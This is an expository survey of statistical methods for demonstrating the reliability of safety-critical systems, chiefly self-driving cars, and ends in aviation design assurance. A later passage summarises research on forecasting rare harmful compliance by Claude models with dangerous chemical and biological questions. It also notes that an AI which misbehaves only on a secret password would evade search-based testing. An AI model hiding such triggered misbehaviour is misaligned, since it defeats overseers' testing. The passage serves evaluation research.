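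Mobileye has a better case for independence than programmers who all work from one specification. Cameras and radar use different physics, so inputs that are hard for one can be easy for the other. Glare that blinds a camera, for example, has little effect on radar. But the subsystems operate on the same roads, and an oddly shaped vehicle or very heavy rain could confuse both. If developers train both on the same labelled examples, errors in the labels could also affect both. The different physics makes a low correlation plausible, but it cannot show that the correlation is below 0.0001. Confirming by testing that the subsystems fail together less than once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours, and the independence argument was meant to make such a long test unnecessary.

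*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) applies the same reasoning to a more modest target of one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours. According to the paper, two independent sensing systems would each need to last only 10,000 hours between failures. This again allows them to fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were fully independent. The paper calls direct testing infeasible because 10 million hours at 30 miles per hour would be 30 billion miles, but the correct figure is 300 million miles.

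This mistake makes the redundancy argument seem more necessary than it is. At 95% confidence, the direct test would take 900 million miles without a dangerous sensing failure, and Waymo's taxis have already driven 271 million miles without a driver. A fleet of that size could also record what each sensing system detected and measure how often the systems fail together. Comparing the two records would reveal objects that only one system missed, but finding objects that both missed would require some other way to know what was on the road.

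## Simulation and extrapolation to rare failures

Road testing is slow mainly because almost every mile is uneventful. In a simulator, a tester can run many copies of a system at once, faster than real time, and choose the conditions each copy faces. Butler and Finelli's exception for slow systems relies on a simple version of this speedup, in which testers skip the idle time between inputs. Engineers do much the same when they test reactor protection systems on simulated demands.

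Fast simulation alone is not enough for the strictest targets. Measuring a failure probability *p* with a typical error of 10% takes about 100 failures, and so about 100/*p* random runs. For one failure in a billion hours, that is 100 billion simulated hours. A simulator running 30 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 processors would need about 380 years. Testers therefore also try to make failures more common in the simulator than in reality, and then correct the estimate for the difference.

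### Importance sampling

The usual method is importance sampling, in which the tester simulates dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and gives those results less weight to compensate. Suppose that one trip in 1,000 is through heavy snow, and that a car crashes on one in 1,000 of those trips and never on any other. Its true crash probability is one in a million per trip. A tester who doesn't know this can estimate it as follows:

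1. Choose a new mix of conditions, such as half the trips in snow.
2. Give each kind of trip a weight, equal to its real frequency divided by its frequency in the test. This is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for a trip in snow and 0.999/0.5, or about 2, for any other trip.
3. Simulate 100,000 trips. About 50,000 will be in snow, and about 50 of those will end in a crash.
4. Add up the weights of the crashes and divide by the number of trips. The result is 50 × 0.002 / 100,000 = 10⁻⁶, which is correct.

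In general, if conditions *x* have probability *P*(*x*) in real use and *Q*(*x*) in the test, then after *n* runs

estimate = (1/*n*) × sum of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) over the runs that failed

With 50 crashes, the typical error is about 14%. Seeing 50 crashes would take 50 million ordinary trips, so the method cuts the testing by a factor of 500.

This works only if the test includes every condition that can cause a failure. Suppose the car also crashes on one in ten trips with the sun very low ahead, and one trip in 10,000 has the sun that low. Low sun then adds 10⁻⁵ to the crash probability, ten times as much as snow does. If the tester never simulates low sun, the estimate stays at 10⁻⁶, though the true probability is eleven times that. More runs would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

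Simulating low sun too rarely is hardly better. If it comes up on one simulated trip in a million, each of those trips has a weight of 100. About 99% of tests with 100,000 trips contain no low-sun crash, and their estimates are again about 10⁻⁶. In the other 1%, a single crash raises the estimate to about 10⁻³. The method is unbiased, meaning that the average over many such tests is correct, but a tester who runs only one will almost certainly get a falsely reassuring answer.

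Splitting is another way to reach rare events. The tester divides the path to the event into stages that are each fairly likely to follow from the last, such as coming within four seconds of a collision, then two, then one. When a run reaches a stage, the simulator copies it and continues each copy with different random events. If one run in ten gets from each stage to the next, the probability of passing through six stages is 10⁻⁶, and under ideal conditions 1,000 runs per stage would measure it with a typical error of about 23%. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) mentions that Webb and colleagues had applied splitting to computer vision. Splitting helps only if the stages lead towards the failure. If a certain date makes the software freeze, copying the runs that came close to a collision will not find the fault any sooner.

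### A simulated highway

Real traffic has too many variables for anyone to choose the best mix by hand, so O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, searched for it automatically with the cross-entropy method. They simulated about 2 kilometres of Interstate 80 in California, with one self-driving car among five others. Neural networks drove the other five, imitating human drivers in government recordings of traffic on that road. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision (how soon the car would hit another vehicle if neither changed course) fell below a chosen threshold.

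The search starts from ordinary traffic. It takes the most dangerous 1% of runs, makes the conditions in those runs more common, and repeats. In the final mix of conditions, the other cars tended to box in the self-driving car, and those behind it drove 20% faster. Dangerous events were 2 to 20 times as common as in ordinary traffic. Because the simulator also ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor, the researchers estimated a total speed-up over road testing of 10 to 300 times per processor.

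They checked the method against ordinary random runs in the same simulator. For the rarest event, 1.3 million ordinary runs gave a probability of 12.4 ± 3.1 per million. With 100,000 runs each, importance sampling gave 19.8 ± 8.9 per million and ordinary sampling gave 20 ± 14. The estimates are compatible, and importance sampling was more precise.

The comparison leaves out the search, which took another 500,000 runs. Ordinary sampling could have matched that precision with about 250,000 runs, so for this one estimate the search used more runs than it saved. For a second driving system, which steered by camera, the search and the estimate together took 70,000 runs, while ordinary sampling would have needed about 180,000.

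The choice of danger measure also affected which events the search found. O'Kelly and colleagues calculated the time to collision from the centre of the car, so sideswipes produced lower values than head-on or rear-end crashes. As a result, many of the rarest events rated as dangerous were sideswipes, which are not necessarily the crashes that hurt people most.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

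A factor of 20 would still leave most strict targets out of reach. Feng, Sun and colleagues achieved factors in the thousands in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). In their simulator, the surrounding cars drive normally almost all the time, but at selected moments one of them may make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. A neural network learned to choose these moments by trial and error, with a reward for making the final crash estimate more precise. Ordinary training had failed because most moments in traffic contain no information about crashes, so the researchers trained the network only on critical moments. In one experiment, this meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps.

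They then counted how many tests it took to estimate a car's crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
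| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

A real Lincoln drove among virtual cars on the two test tracks. This setup makes testing a physical car much safer, but it provides weak evidence about whether the car's sensors would detect real vehicles.

On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic caused a crash in about one run in 310, compared with one in 6.3 million in ordinary traffic. That is about 20,000 times as often, but the speed-up was only about a tenth of that because the crashes had very unequal weights. An estimate that depends mostly on a few heavily weighted crashes is less precise.

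To check the result, the researchers also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed, both overall and for each type of crash. This is a much stronger check than O'Kelly and colleagues could make, but nobody could repeat it on the test tracks because that would take tens of millions of physical tests.

In one version of the training, the network learned from traffic it was controlling. It caused more and more crashes as training continued, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. This version would have seemed better if the test were judged by the number of crashes it produced.

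Feng and colleagues built their ordinary traffic from recordings of real driving, so they treat its crash rate as representative of the real world. Their simulation varies the other vehicles and the shape of the road, but they leave weather and several other conditions to future work. A car that fails only in fog would therefore pass their test, however often the other cars were made to provoke crashes.

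### Comparing the simulator with the road

None of these checks compared a simulated crash rate with crashes on real roads. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a way to make such comparisons. They are also concerned about scenario-based testing, in which developers choose difficult situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and check that the car handles them. Passing every scenario doesn't show how likely the car is to crash. To calculate that, the tester has to multiply the probability of failure in each kind of scenario by how often that kind occurs in real driving, and add up the results.

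Zhao and colleagues show that chosen scenarios can find faults faster or slower than random driving, depending on where the faults are, although developers often assume that they are at least faster. If a developer divides the tests equally among 100 kinds of scenario, a fault in a scenario that makes up 0.01% of real driving could appear in 100 times as many tests as it would with random driving, but a fault in a scenario that makes up 20% could appear in only a twentieth as many.

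Their comparison starts by splitting the gap between a simulated failure rate and one measured on the road into three parts: chance variation in the simulated runs, chance variation in the road tests, and the simulator's own bias. More simulated runs reduce only the first of these. They illustrate this with invented figures for near misses, which are common enough to measure:

- In 500 road tests there are 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%.
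- In 2,000 simulated tests there are 45, a rate of 2.25%.
- The tester wants 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but the calculation gives only 83%.

In the example, the tester runs another 2,000 simulations, the simulated rate happens to rise to 2.55%, and the confidence reaches 91%. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, even an unlimited number of simulations would have raised the confidence only to 85%, because 500 road tests are too few to rule out a larger gap. The tester then improves the simulator, which raises the simulated rate to 2.9%, and the simulator passes.

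After passing, the simulator runs 50,000 tests and gives a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval applies only to the rate in the simulator, and with a permitted error of two percentage points, the rate on the road could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 4.8%.

The comparison is much harder for crashes because a few hundred road tests will usually contain none, so a simulator that never produces a crash would appear to match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and add that two failure rates can agree even if the failures themselves are quite different. They consider a hazard that the simulator misses far more serious than a simulated crash that could never happen.

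Large fleets could provide a better comparison. Waymo's record of 183 injury crashes is enough to measure the real rate to within about 15%, so a factor-of-two error in a simulator of the same streets would be easy to detect. But the record contains only three crashes with a serious injury or death, far too few to check a simulator's predicted rate of such crashes.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases so far

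A tester who has seen no failures can sometimes measure how close the system came to one, and extrapolate from that to estimate the failure rate. This is easier for language models than for cars. A language model generates its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and then comply. Testers can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model, even if it has never given that answer.

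Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability of a question. Most of them work at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to predict the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands of questions after testing only a few hundred. If *Q*(*n*) is the value that only one question in *n* exceeds, their method assumes that for large *n*

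−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*⁻ᵏ

and finds *C* and *k* from the ten highest values in the test. Suppose one question in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, one question in 10,000 will be above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will be above 1.7%.

To test this, they generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and gave them to two Claude models and their base versions. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 questions and compared them with the highest value in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the questions, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the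 time.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A developer could therefore use the method as a warning that a model is likely to misbehave at scale, but a low forecast would not be enough to show that the model is safe.

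Jones and colleagues also assume that test questions and real questions come from the same source, which was true in their experiments. Real attackers change their questions when the first attempts fail, so the worst question a deployed model receives may be more dangerous than the trend predicts.

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, compared extrapolation with importance sampling on much rarer events. They studied how often a random input would make a tiny language model choose one particular next word or word fragment. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities of outputs as rare as one in a billion. They then used each method to estimate those probabilities with only about 65,000 runs.

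Their best extrapolation method split the model's internal state into two parts and treated the parts as independent. This let them combine every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 samples into more than 4 billion artificial ones. Given many more samples, the method improved for a while and then stopped, still performing worse than importance sampling, because the two parts were not really independent. Multiplying failure probabilities for redundant software fails for the same reason.

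On the largest model, their average squared errors correspond to these typical errors:

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| The same guess for every output | factor of 14 |
| Extrapolation from a bell curve | factor of 12 |
| Extrapolation assuming independent parts | factor of 9 |
| Importance sampling, changing each input word separately | factor of 7 or 8 |
| Importance sampling, taking combinations of words into account | factor of 5 |

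Even these figures overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, and the researchers adjusted them using the true probabilities of other outputs, which a tester would not have.

Importance sampling did best here, but it has to find examples of the failure, which is sometimes impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. No search could find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. An AI system that misbehaves only when it sees a secret password would be just as hard to catch by searching, and treating its behaviour as random wouldn't help, because someone chose the password deliberately.

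### The limit set by doubt about the simulator

More runs don't fix a mistaken operational profile. In the snow example, if snow actually falls on one trip in 100, the estimate is ten times too low. The tester can correct this without new runs by recalculating the weights, but only after discovering the mistake. Simulations of Mcity, the urban test track that Feng and colleagues used, rely on traffic data from intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, according to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023). Drivers elsewhere may behave differently. O'Kelly and colleagues also note that recordings of human traffic don't show how people act around self-driving cars.

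The test oracle, which judges whether the system behaved correctly, can also depend on a simulator. If a safety monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that telling which requires reconstructing what would have happened without the braking, and that the answer depends on the model used.

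Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the simulator would not show the relevant failures even if the real system had them. In that case, a clean test is no evidence of safety. Three million clean runs would give 95% confidence in a failure rate below one in a million if the simulator were known to be sound. Allowing for the 5% chance that it isn't lowers the confidence to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. With 4.6 million clean runs it is 94%, and no number of runs can raise it above 95%.

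Bayes' rule shows how this limit depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. Let *g* be the assessor's prior probability that the system meets its target, and suppose the test is long enough for a sound simulator to expose any system that does not. If the doubt about the simulator is unrelated to the doubt about the system, a clean test leaves the assessor with

probability that the system meets its target = *g* / (*g* + 0.05 × (1 − *g*))

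| Before the test | After any number of clean runs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.4% |

An assessor who starts undecided ends with about 95% confidence in the system. A sceptic who starts at 10% reaches only 69%, because a clean result from a system that seemed likely to fail is also a reason to suspect the simulator. For the sceptic, the probability that the simulator is misleading rises from 5% to about 34%.

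A 5% chance that the simulator is misleading is very large next to a strict target. If the real system would in that case fail once in 100,000 hours, that chance alone adds 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour to the expected rate, which is 500 times the aviation target.

Reducing doubt about a simulator requires evidence from outside it. A tester who used road data alone would have to wait for the rare failures to happen on the road, which simulation was meant to avoid. Zhao and colleagues think the case for a simulator has to combine comparisons with the road and evidence about how well its developers modelled the physics. They leave the Bayesian argument that would combine the two to future work.

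## Adding prior evidence to test results

An assessor's prior beliefs about a system affect what they can conclude from a test without failures, whether in a simulator, on the road or at a reactor. Taking into account evidence of how engineers built and checked the system should reduce the testing needed, but an assessor who overstates that evidence may approve an unsafe system.

Littlewood and Strigini's gamma distribution requires an opinion about every possible failure rate, and no engineer has beliefs that detailed. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain value. Many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

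### One belief and its worst case

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) to examine a shortcut they had seen engineers use. An engineer who needs to claim a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand instead collects enough evidence to be 99% confident in 10⁻⁵, then treats the weaker claim of 10⁻³ as certain.

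Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − *x* that the failure probability is at most *y*. In the worst case that fits this belief, the failure probability is exactly *y* if the expert is right, and the system fails on every demand if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

*y*(1 − *x*) + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

With *y* = 10⁻⁵ and *x* = 0.01, this is about 0.01, ten times the figure the engineer wanted to treat as certain. The shortcut would work only if the expert were just over 99.9% confident in 10⁻⁵.

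A little testing helps a lot here, because a system that always fails cannot pass any test. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst case consistent with the expert's belief gives a failure probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ on the next demand.

### Fewer miles for automated cars

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. The assessor supplies three numbers:

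- ε is the death rate that the developers are aiming for. In the example it is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a hundredth of the human rate.
- *g* is the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the car already meets that goal.
- The last number is the lowest death rate that the assessor thinks possible. It is 10⁻¹⁵ per mile in the example, because a tyre can fail even if the software is perfect.

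Their theorem says that after *n* miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the death rate is no higher than *p* is at least

*g*(1 − ε)ⁿ / (*g*(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − *g*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

as long as ε is below *p*. The least favourable prior puts all the doubt just above *p*. If the car were much worse than that, it would probably have killed someone during the test, so the clean run would be good evidence against it. A car that only just misses the target is the hardest to rule out.

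The calculation is simplest if the assessor is 90% confident that the car is perfect, meaning that it has no fault that could ever cause a death. Then ε is zero, and the odds before the test are 9 to 1 in the car's favour. For 95% confidence they have to reach 19 to 1, so the clean run has to multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1. A perfect car is certain to pass. The test is therefore long enough once a car with death rate *p* would have only a 9/19 chance of passing, about 47%:

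(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 9/19, so *n* ≈ 0.75/*p*

At the human death rate this is 69 million miles, compared with the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Using the goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ instead of perfection gives almost the same answer. The saving disappears quickly as prior confidence falls:

| Confidence in perfection before the test | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence | At the human death rate |
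|---|---|---|
| 95% | none | none |
| 90% | 0.75/*p* | 69 million |
| 80% | 1.6/*p* | 143 million |
| 50% | 2.9/*p* | 270 million |
| 10% | 5.1/*p* | 472 million |
| 1% | 7.5/*p* | 692 million |

An assessor who starts undecided needs almost exactly the usual 3/*p*, and a sceptic needs more. A car no safer than human drivers would pass the 69-million-mile test nearly half the time, so most of the final 95% confidence comes from what the assessor believed before the test.

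For the same reason, the method doesn't make aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour achievable. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the system is perfect would still need about 750 million failure-free hours to demonstrate that rate. Starting at 94% would reduce that to 190 million.

One death during the test greatly increases the mileage needed. An assessor who believed the car was perfect has to give up that belief, and one who believed it met the goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ would need about 1.6 billion miles in total instead of 69 million. The exact Poisson test with one death allowed takes 435 million miles. The least favourable prior now puts a good car's death rate at the lowest possible value, 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a death is least likely at that rate. The mileage needed therefore depends on the lowest possible rate, which nobody knows very well. If the assessor took the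 developers' goal as that rate, about 500 million miles would be enough.

The least favourable prior also depends on the question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 2020 extension of this work, warns against finding the worst case for one question and using it to answer another. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in the car before any testing. The prior that places the remaining 10% at the human death rate gives an average of about 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile. But the assessor has not said how bad the car might be if that confidence is misplaced. The worst case for the average is a 10% chance that the car kills someone every mile, which gives an average of 0.1 deaths per mile.

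### What could justify 90% confidence

A neural network that drives a car is unlikely to justify 90% confidence, because nobody can yet prove that its design is correct. Zhao and colleagues consider instead a simple safety system that backs it up. This system might only have to bring the car to a safe stop, so it could do without machine learning, and engineers could verify it by conventional methods. In the 2020 paper, they suggest basing the confidence figure on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of dangerous faults over long use, and then allowing for doubts about the data. Failure-free runs in simulation could raise the figure.

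There is hardly any history to use for strict targets. By the formula Littlewood and Strigini applied to aircraft types, success in all eight earlier systems would justify 90% confidence in the ninth. But showing that even one earlier car met the goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, a hundred times the distance the method is supposed to shorten. The 2020 paper acknowledges that more research is needed to find support for such strong beliefs.

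Modest targets are much easier to demonstrate. Suppose a farm vehicle may fail at most once in 1,000 miles and its developers aim for once in 10,000. If they are already 90% confident that it meets their goal, the required test shrinks from 3,000 miles without a failure to about 830. Checking an earlier vehicle against the goal would take 30,000 miles without a failure, and a manufacturer could feasibly run that test eight times.

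Developers also have records of disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over from the automated system. These are far more common than crashes, but the 2020 paper advises against using a falling rate directly as evidence of safety. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss a real danger. They may also pay less attention as the car improves, which could contribute to the fall in takeovers.

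### A complex channel and a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) also base a result on a simple safety system, in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Channel A does the complicated work and presumably contains faults. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state, so the system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.

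Let *p*ᴀ be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and *q*ʙ the probability that B is imperfect. Since B can fail only if it is imperfect,

probability of system failure ≤ *p*ᴀ × *q*ʙ

The probability that A fails on a demand can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect, because the two are independent. Whether B contains a fault was settled when the engineers finished building it, so it doesn't depend on the demand. If A fails, the demand was probably hard, but hard demands arrive just as often whether or not B has a fault, so A's failure is no evidence about B's perfection. Multiplying the two channels' failure rates would be wrong, because a hard demand makes both channels more likely to fail. The formula conservatively assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

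In the earlier example of hard inputs, two programs that each failed once in 1,000 runs failed together once in 10,000. If B instead has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and A still fails once in 1,000 demands, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. This is an average over all the ways B might have turned out. There is a 999 in 1,000 chance that B is perfect and the system never fails dangerously. Otherwise, the system may fail as often as A does, in every copy and for as long as it is in service.

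An assessor doesn't know either probability exactly, and the two can go wrong together. If the engineers misunderstood what the system was supposed to do, A may fail more often than the assessor thinks and B may also be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability *C* that some common cause defeats both channels. The chance of failure becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*ᴀ × *P*ʙ

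where *P*ᴀ and *P*ʙ are the assessor's average estimates if there is no common cause. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* works through a case in which both estimates are 10⁻³. It takes *C* as 10⁻⁵, which it describes as the lowest common-cause figure that the British nuclear industry accepts. The total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and ten-elevenths of it comes from the common cause. Improving either channel would make almost no difference.

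The estimate of 10⁻³ for the probability that B is imperfect also needs support. The theorem prover might be unsound, for example, or the formal specification might be incomplete. By the formula used for aircraft types, the assessor would need about 1,000 comparable systems that passed the same checks and turned out to have no faults. Little such data exists, so 10⁻³ is probably optimistic.

### Tests that may not be independent

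All of these calculations assume that test results are independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) replaced that assumption with a second belief, how confident the assessor is that the results are independent. In their model, a failure can make another failure on the next run more or less likely. For instance, a sudden change in driving conditions could cause a car to make several mistakes in a row.

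Even slight doubt about independence can have a strange effect. Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. The assessor also thinks there is a 1% chance that results are positively correlated. In the worst case under the model, the assessor's confidence goes up and then down again:

| Clean tests | Confidence that the system meets the target |
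|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 55,000 | 97.5% |
| 300,000 | 79% |
| 500,000 | 34% |
| 1 million | 0.3% |

A system that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail about five times in 500,000 tests. A run of 500,000 tests without a failure is more likely if the results are so strongly correlated that one success guarantees the next. In that case, a system that misses its reliability target could pass any number of tests. In practice, the test inputs may all have been easy, or the oracle may have missed failures.

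It would be odd to distrust a system because it never fails. The assessor's confidence falls partly because the assessor allows for failure rates below one in 100,000 without specifying how probable they are, so the least favourable prior gives them no probability. If the assessor is instead 75% confident that the system is perfect, perfection can explain a failure-free run of any length, and confidence keeps rising towards a limit of about 98.7%.

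Salako and Zhao also found that one or two failures can help in the long run. A record with both successes and failures rules out perfect correlation, under which every test would have the same result. Confidence can then approach 100%, though only after far more testing.

### Carrying evidence across a software change

A taxi company that wants its old miles to count towards a new software release has to say how the two versions are related. In the 2020 paper, the assessor does this by stating a confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and has reached 95% confidence by the method above. The new version then needs this many clean miles of its own to reach 95%:

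| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the old version had driven about 93 million clean miles, an assessor with 99% confidence would not need to test the new one. An assessor with 80% confidence would still need about 160 million clean miles from the new version, however far the old one had driven.

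With 80% confidence, the new version needs more than the 69 million miles that would be enough if the assessor ignored the old version and started again. It needs more because starting again assumes 90% confidence that the new version meets the developers' goal, whereas the calculation with both versions applies that 90% only to the old one. If the same evidence also supports 90% confidence in the new version, the assessor should say so and use that figure.

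Being 99% sure that an update has done no harm requires strong evidence. A long record of improvement cannot establish this, because the failure rate can fall on average even if some updates make the car more dangerous. A model that extrapolates the trend would not reflect a bad update until the next failure. The 2020 paper suggests testing each release in simulators before it goes on the road, keeping a library of regression tests (checks that old problems have not come back), and restricting how the neural network may change in training.

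### Releasing a system in stages

Early operation can also serve as evidence for wider use. The developer releases a few vehicles and expands the fleet as their record grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini formalised this approach in 2022 as "confidence bootstrapping", according to Salako and Muhammad. At each stage, the assessor calculates the lowest probability, given the stated beliefs, that the system will get through the next period without a failure.

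Belief in perfection is especially useful here, because a perfect system never fails however long it runs. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* gives lifetime freedom from failure as one of the main reasons for estimating it. Suppose the next stage is 10 million miles, and compare an observer who has no prior opinion with an assessor who began 90% confident in perfection:

| Clean miles so far | Chance of a failure in the next 10 million miles, no prior opinion | Highest chance, 90% confident in perfection |
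|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 91% | 7.3% |
| 10 million | 50% | 2.6% |
| 100 million | 9% | 0.4% |

The assessor's risk was at most 10% even before the first mile. An assessor who began with 50% confidence would face a risk of up to 17% after 10 million miles without a failure, so a cautious schedule depends on the prior as much as a test does. A small first stage still limits the damage if the prior was wrong, because a very unreliable system will probably fail while few people are using it.

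### Failures recorded without their type

Salako and Muhammad showed in August 2026 that a method that always takes the worst case is not safe to use on a crude record. They studied a safety monitor that checks each of a car's proposed manoeuvres and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Telling these apart takes careful review of sensor data, so a log may record only that the monitor failed.

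In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's total error rate is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, and needs to be 95% confident in some weaker claim. They proved four theorems, covering records with and without the type of failure under two assumptions about the lowest possible error rates. One assumption sets a minimum only for the total error rate, while the other sets a separate minimum of 10⁻¹⁵ for both false alarms and missed dangers.

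As long as nothing fails, all four theorems require the same number of clean decisions. After a failure they differ enormously. Suppose the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then one mistake, and the assessor wants to return to 95% confidence in the claim that the clean record had supported:

| Type of failure | Minimum error rate | Further clean decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | Either assumption | about 10¹⁰ |
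| Recorded | Separate minimum for each type | about 10¹³ |
| Recorded | Minimum for the total only | no number is enough |

At ten decisions a second, 10¹⁰ decisions would take one monitor about 32 years and 10¹³ would take 32,000.

The more detailed record leads to a harsher result because it shows which type of mistake the monitor made. Suppose the mistake was a missed danger. If the assessor has set a minimum only for the total, a good monitor might make nothing but false alarms. If so, a single missed danger proves that this monitor is not good, and no later success can change that. An assessor who knows only that something failed cannot draw this conclusion, because the mistake could have been a false alarm.

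The result in the last row depends on a peculiar belief about good monitors, and the 10¹³ figure depends on a minimum of 10⁻¹⁵ that would be hard to justify precisely. These numbers matter less than the reason for the gap, which is that the method guarantees the worst case only for the evidence and statistical model it is given. Salako and Muhammad cite a similar finding by Popov, also from 2026. A conservative calculation that ignored a car's different operating modes was sometimes more optimistic than one that modelled them.

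They propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that the record allows and using the lowest answer. With two unexplained failures, the assessor would try two false alarms, two missed dangers, and one of each. This works only if the assessor can set a minimum for each type, since otherwise the lowest answer is zero. Published error rates for similar detectors could help set one. The paper assumes that reviewers are right about the failures they classify, and it doesn't convert errors per decision into crashes per mile.

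### Relying on expert judgement

The main objection to this approach is that the required mileage depends on an expert's opinion. For the same car, an expert who is 80% confident in it will ask for 143 million miles, one who is 90% confident will ask for 69 million, and one who is 95% confident will ask for none. Developers therefore have an incentive to look for the most confident expert.

Bishop and colleagues reply that judgement is unavoidable, because even a plain statistical test relies on someone judging that the inputs matched real use and that the oracle caught every failure. They recall that when British regulators licensed the Sizewell B reactor, nobody made clear how confident the assessors were in the figure they accepted for its protection software, or how confident they needed to be. Putting a number on that confidence at least lets others challenge it. Salako and Muhammad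 add that there are established procedures for questioning experts, which an American study of nuclear risk used where data were scarce. They also recommend repeating the calculation over the whole range of beliefs that an expert could defend.

This is a good defence of using judgement, but it doesn't make any particular judgement correct. Careful questioning cannot give experts experience of failure rates near 10⁻¹⁰. The method prevents an assessor from reading too much into a belief, but it doesn't protect against a belief that was too confident to begin with.

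One way to depend less on any single expert is to calculate and publish the lowest prior confidence at which a record supports the claim. A record of 69 million miles without a death would be enough only for people who were already at least 90% confident that the car was perfect. The required confidence falls to 49% with 275 million miles and to 10% with 472 million. Regulators and the public could then decide for themselves whether the evidence about the car's design justifies that much prior confidence.

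## Civil aviation and certification by design assurance

Aviation regulators approve safety-critical software on evidence about how engineers designed and checked it, and don't ask anyone to turn that evidence into a probability. This approach is called design assurance, though the regulators write "development assurance". The two most influential regulators for airliners, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), now use the same categories for the severity of failures.

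### From a hazard to a number

Some airliners have computers that can tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that pitches the nose up or down. Early in the design of such an airliner, the manufacturer carries out a functional hazard assessment, which lists what could go wrong with each function and how bad the result would be. One entry is that the stabiliser moves fully nose-down by itself and the pilots cannot recover. The manufacturer classifies this failure condition as catastrophic, which under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) means that two or more people would die, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

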